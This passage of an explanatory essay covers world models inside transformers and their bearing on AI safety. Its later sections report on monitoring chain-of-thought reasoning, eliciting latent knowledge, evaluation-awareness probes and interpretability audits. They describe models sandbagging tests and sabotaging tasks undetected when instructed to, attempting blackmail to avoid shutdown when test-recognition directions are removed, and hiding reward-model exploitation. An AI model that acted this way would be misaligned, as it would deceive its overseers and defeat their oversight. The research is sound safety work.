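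Whether training finds a better solution depends partly on the data and on how long training lasts. Networks trained on random taxi routes and random Othello games were much more coherent than those trained on shortest paths and championship games. The fractal became clear only gradually, and the network that wrote robot programs acquired most of its information about the programs' meaning in the last quarter of training.

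A network's depth can determine whether it is able to use what it encodes. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from the one-layer networks, but editing the encoded board didn't change the predicted moves as it should have. A four-layer network with only one head per layer did use its encoded board, much as the eight-layer network did.

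The failure in the one-layer networks is to be expected, because only the final matrix comes after the first layer, and it can't combine information about several squares to work out whether a move is legal. In the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers also had no effect. The result is better evidence of how many layers a network needs after computing the board state than of whether small networks represent the board.

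The training objective can also be changed so that the model no longer benefits from shortcuts. Teoh and colleagues do this with Next-Latent Prediction, which adds a small second network trained to predict the transformer's next activation from its current activation and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, every activation must be a belief state. Starting from a single activation, one can repeatedly predict a token and update the activation without looking back at the text, so the first activation must already contain everything relevant to the future. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the model can always use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

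With this objective, the network solved nearly all of the path-star graphs. On the Manhattan routes, the effective number of dimensions in its activations fell from 160 to 53. The benefit for ordinary language was much smaller. The average score of models with 1.3 billion parameters on eight standard tests rose from 58.8% to at most 59.2%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse.

Another approach is to train a network to predict several tokens ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show that this makes the representations of histories with the same future more similar, as a belief state would. But it can also strengthen transitions that never occur. They trained a very simple linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened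 the step from A to D, which is in neither path, because C and D both lead to E.

In transformers trained on random graphs, predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the average probability of a given illegal shortcut from 0.003% to 0.010% and lowered the total probability of legal steps from 99.5% to 98.5%. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also tying the predictions to the network's own later activations. On shortest-path taxi routes, this raised the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14. Vafa and colleagues measured a much higher score, 0.50, after training on random walks, although their random-walk model was also much larger. For this map at least, the choice of training routes seems to have mattered more than the training objective.

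### Whether good predictors converge

If the best prediction determines the belief states, all perfect predictors of the same data should distinguish the same histories. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from text and others from images. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the ones that work for many, and that training favours simple solutions.

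Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of language models with vision models. They took pictures with captions and checked whether the captions nearest to each other in a language model belonged to the pictures nearest to each other in a vision model. The overlap grew as the language models got better at predicting text, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They left open whether this score reflects strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

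Similar representations can also arise without a shared model of the world. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months and the maps of places from word counts, and networks trained on similar text will share those counts. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* raises a different objection, that a system's representations depend on what it needs for its own way of acting, so two systems' representations would match only as far as their needs overlap.

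The orbit networks are more direct evidence against the idea that better prediction leads to the true model, because the more accurate ones seemed to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, instead of computing forces.

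## What internal world models imply for AI safety

Prediction may not guarantee a world model, but even a partial one matters for AI safety. If researchers can read a system's world model, they can check the system's outputs against it. A system also needs some information about its overseers to deceive them. And if its world model is inconsistent, it may fail in untested conditions.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

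Developers can watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that this has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

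These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide something. OpenAI found no hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

Looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times, could add to the problem because they let a model carry out more steps before it has to write down intermediate results. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

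### Checking reports against activations

The case for reading activations instead goes like this:

1. A capable model represents facts that its users can't check for themselves.
2. Researchers can train a probe to read those facts.
3. The probe reads what the model represents, and not something that merely agrees with it in the cases people can check.
4. Researchers can therefore catch a false report by comparing it with the probe's reading.

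Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the third premise is hard to secure. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. A predictor inside the system takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs what the camera would show next. The system carries out a plan if people would like the predicted footage. Such a plan might stop a thief, but it might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the information people lack should be somewhere inside it.

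One remedy is to train a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would give those answers. One is a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's own information into an answer. The other is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

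| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reliable label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | still there | still there | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | empty stand | gone | gone | yes |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | lump of glass | gone | gone | yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | diamond | gone | still there | no |

They differ only in the last row, which nobody can label reliably. If people label a perfect fake as the real diamond, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

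Keeping the probe linear doesn't solve this. Let $t=+1$ if the diamond is there and $-1$ if it is gone, and let $b$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to what a viewer would believe. Suppose the activations contain the two numbers $a\,t$ and $c\,b$, where $a$ and $c$ are the strengths of the two encodings. In the training cases $t=b$, so many probes fit perfectly. The one with the smallest weights, which standard training methods favour, gives the score

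$$\frac{a^2t+c^2b}{a^2+c^2}$$

In the perfect fake, the diamond is gone ($t=-1$) but the viewer believes it is safe ($b=+1$). If the network encodes the viewer's belief twice as strongly as the truth, the probe's score is 0.6, which wrongly indicates that the diamond is safe. Language models encode both the truth and a character's belief, at least in short stories where the character is wrong about where something is.

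The predictor may also divide up the world differently from people. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor might represent what is at each point in space. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of translating between the two "ontology identification". In a mild example, linear probes of Othello-GPT failed with the labels "black or white" but succeeded with "mine or yours". But the researchers could tell which labels worked because they knew the true board.

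Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. Experiments so far are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. This is weaker evidence about the vault, because people could have labelled the correct answers in these experiments.

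Editing a direction might show whether it encodes where the diamond is or what a viewer believes. The edit should change what the predictor expects a jeweller to find on examining the stone if the direction encodes the diamond's location, but only what it expects viewers to say if the direction encodes a belief. This test works only if the deception has some consequence that people can check.

### Recognising a test

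A second argument concerns what a system would need in order to deceive its overseers:

1. A system that misbehaves only when it can get away with it has to tell those occasions from others.
2. To plan around its overseers, it has to predict what they will notice and how they will react.
3. Both require information about the overseers and about its own situation.
4. Researchers can look for that information in its activations.

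Finding this information in a model doesn't show that the model is deceptive. A model that predicts text can represent the people it deals with for harmless reasons, as the work on user models showed. But if a model can recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to separate prompts about testing from those about ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grew steadily with size.

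Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models represent about being tested with what they write. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each model's best layer, the probe scored a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen user prompt over 70% of the time (chance is 50%). But a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

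Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction made models mention tests more often, even though the direction doesn't predict their answers when the activations are left unedited. In the Olmo 3 models, the distinction was already present after training on text prediction alone and became clearer with fine-tuning.

Devbunova (2026) argues in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that many probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested may only detect the layout of a benchmark question. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, then had another model rewrite the chats as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests. When it was retrained on benchmark questions and chats that each appeared in both formats, it made this mistake only 7.2%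 of the time. However, the held-out prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the retrained probe may have learned to recognise the collections.

The objection applies less to Heidari and colleagues' probe, because its training pairs shared a format. But their test prompts differed in format, so layout could still have affected the scores. Probing alone therefore gives moderate evidence that models distinguish tests from ordinary use, and weak evidence that they have a concept of being tested.

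### Reading the words a model might say

A stronger test comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no labels. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

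$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

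The team then used the lens on a well-known safety test. In the test, an AI assistant with access to company email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words indicating an artificial scenario and ran the test 180 times with and without this edit.

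| | Unedited | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test evidently contributed to Claude's good behaviour, but it wasn't the main cause, because the edited model still declined in 93% of runs.

The lens also detected objectives that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions, and never appeared in a comparison model without that training. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among about twenty ordinary words.

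Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens describes a part of the activations that accounts for at most 10% of their variation, and the model can use information outside that part. When Claude continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, yet the lens showed no numbers. When Claude was asked how long a line was, the lens did show the number, and changing that number changed the answer. A well-practised harmful behaviour might likewise not use the part of the activations that the lens describes.

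The lens also outputs only single words, and a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related. Propositional probes recover such relations, but only those someone has chosen in advance. The lens is therefore better suited to flagging a conversation for review than to reconstructing the model's representation of the situation.

### World models that people can check

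The remaining argument is about mistakes, which need no deception:

1. A model can do well on familiar cases even if its predictions don't fit one consistent world.
2. Unfamiliar conditions expose the inconsistencies, as detours did for the taxi models.
3. No test can cover every condition in which people will use the model.
4. For high-stakes uses, safety should therefore rest on a world model that people can inspect.

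The second premise holds only sometimes. The taxi model trained on random walks got a middling coherence score but still handled most detours, so a low score isn't enough to predict how often a model will fail. A low score is still a reason to be less reassured by good results on familiar cases.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes systems with three explicit parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model may leave out details irrelevant to safety, but where effects are uncertain, it should if possible include too many rather than too few.

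For a taxi, the world model could be the street map, the specification could be "never enter a closed street", and a program could check every route. In the vault example, if the world model leaves out the possibility of a fake, the verifier can correctly prove that the camera will show a diamond even if the real one is gone. The proposal moves the risk from a network nobody can read to a description people can inspect and argue about. That seems a real gain for a street map or a machine, but it is much less clear that anyone could adequately describe how a chatbot affects its users.

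In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related approach called "Scientist AI", which would build explanations of the world and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. The approach addresses the problem that a more coherent world model, which should cause fewer accidents, would also help a system with bad aims predict its overseers.

### How far board games carry over

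The methods used to study board-game models carry over to safety work better than their success rates do. A probe for deception needs a baseline, just as a probe for board state does, and edits should produce a specific predicted change. In both settings, probes and edits can fail if researchers choose the wrong layer or labels.

Othello-GPT's nearly perfect representation of the board is a poor guide to what a monitor will find in a language model. Othello-GPT represents the whole board after every move, whereas CodeLlama seemed to work out a box's contents only when asked about them. A monitor that reads a language model's activations at the wrong moment may therefore find nothing, and questioning the model may prompt the inference the monitor was meant to detect.

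High accuracy is also less useful when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and a probe is right 99% of the time about both honest and deceptive answers, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer it catches. The chess networks are a further warning, because an opponent that searched for weaknesses could force errors from networks that were almost always right in ordinary games.

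The largest gap concerns the vault problem. In Othello, a careful observer's beliefs about the board match the true board, so researchers can't tell from a probe's success which of the two it would follow if they differed. They could test this by training a network on games along with reports from a commentator who misses some of the flips. Knowing both the true board and the commentator's version, they could then train a probe only on positions where the two agree and see which it follows where they differ.
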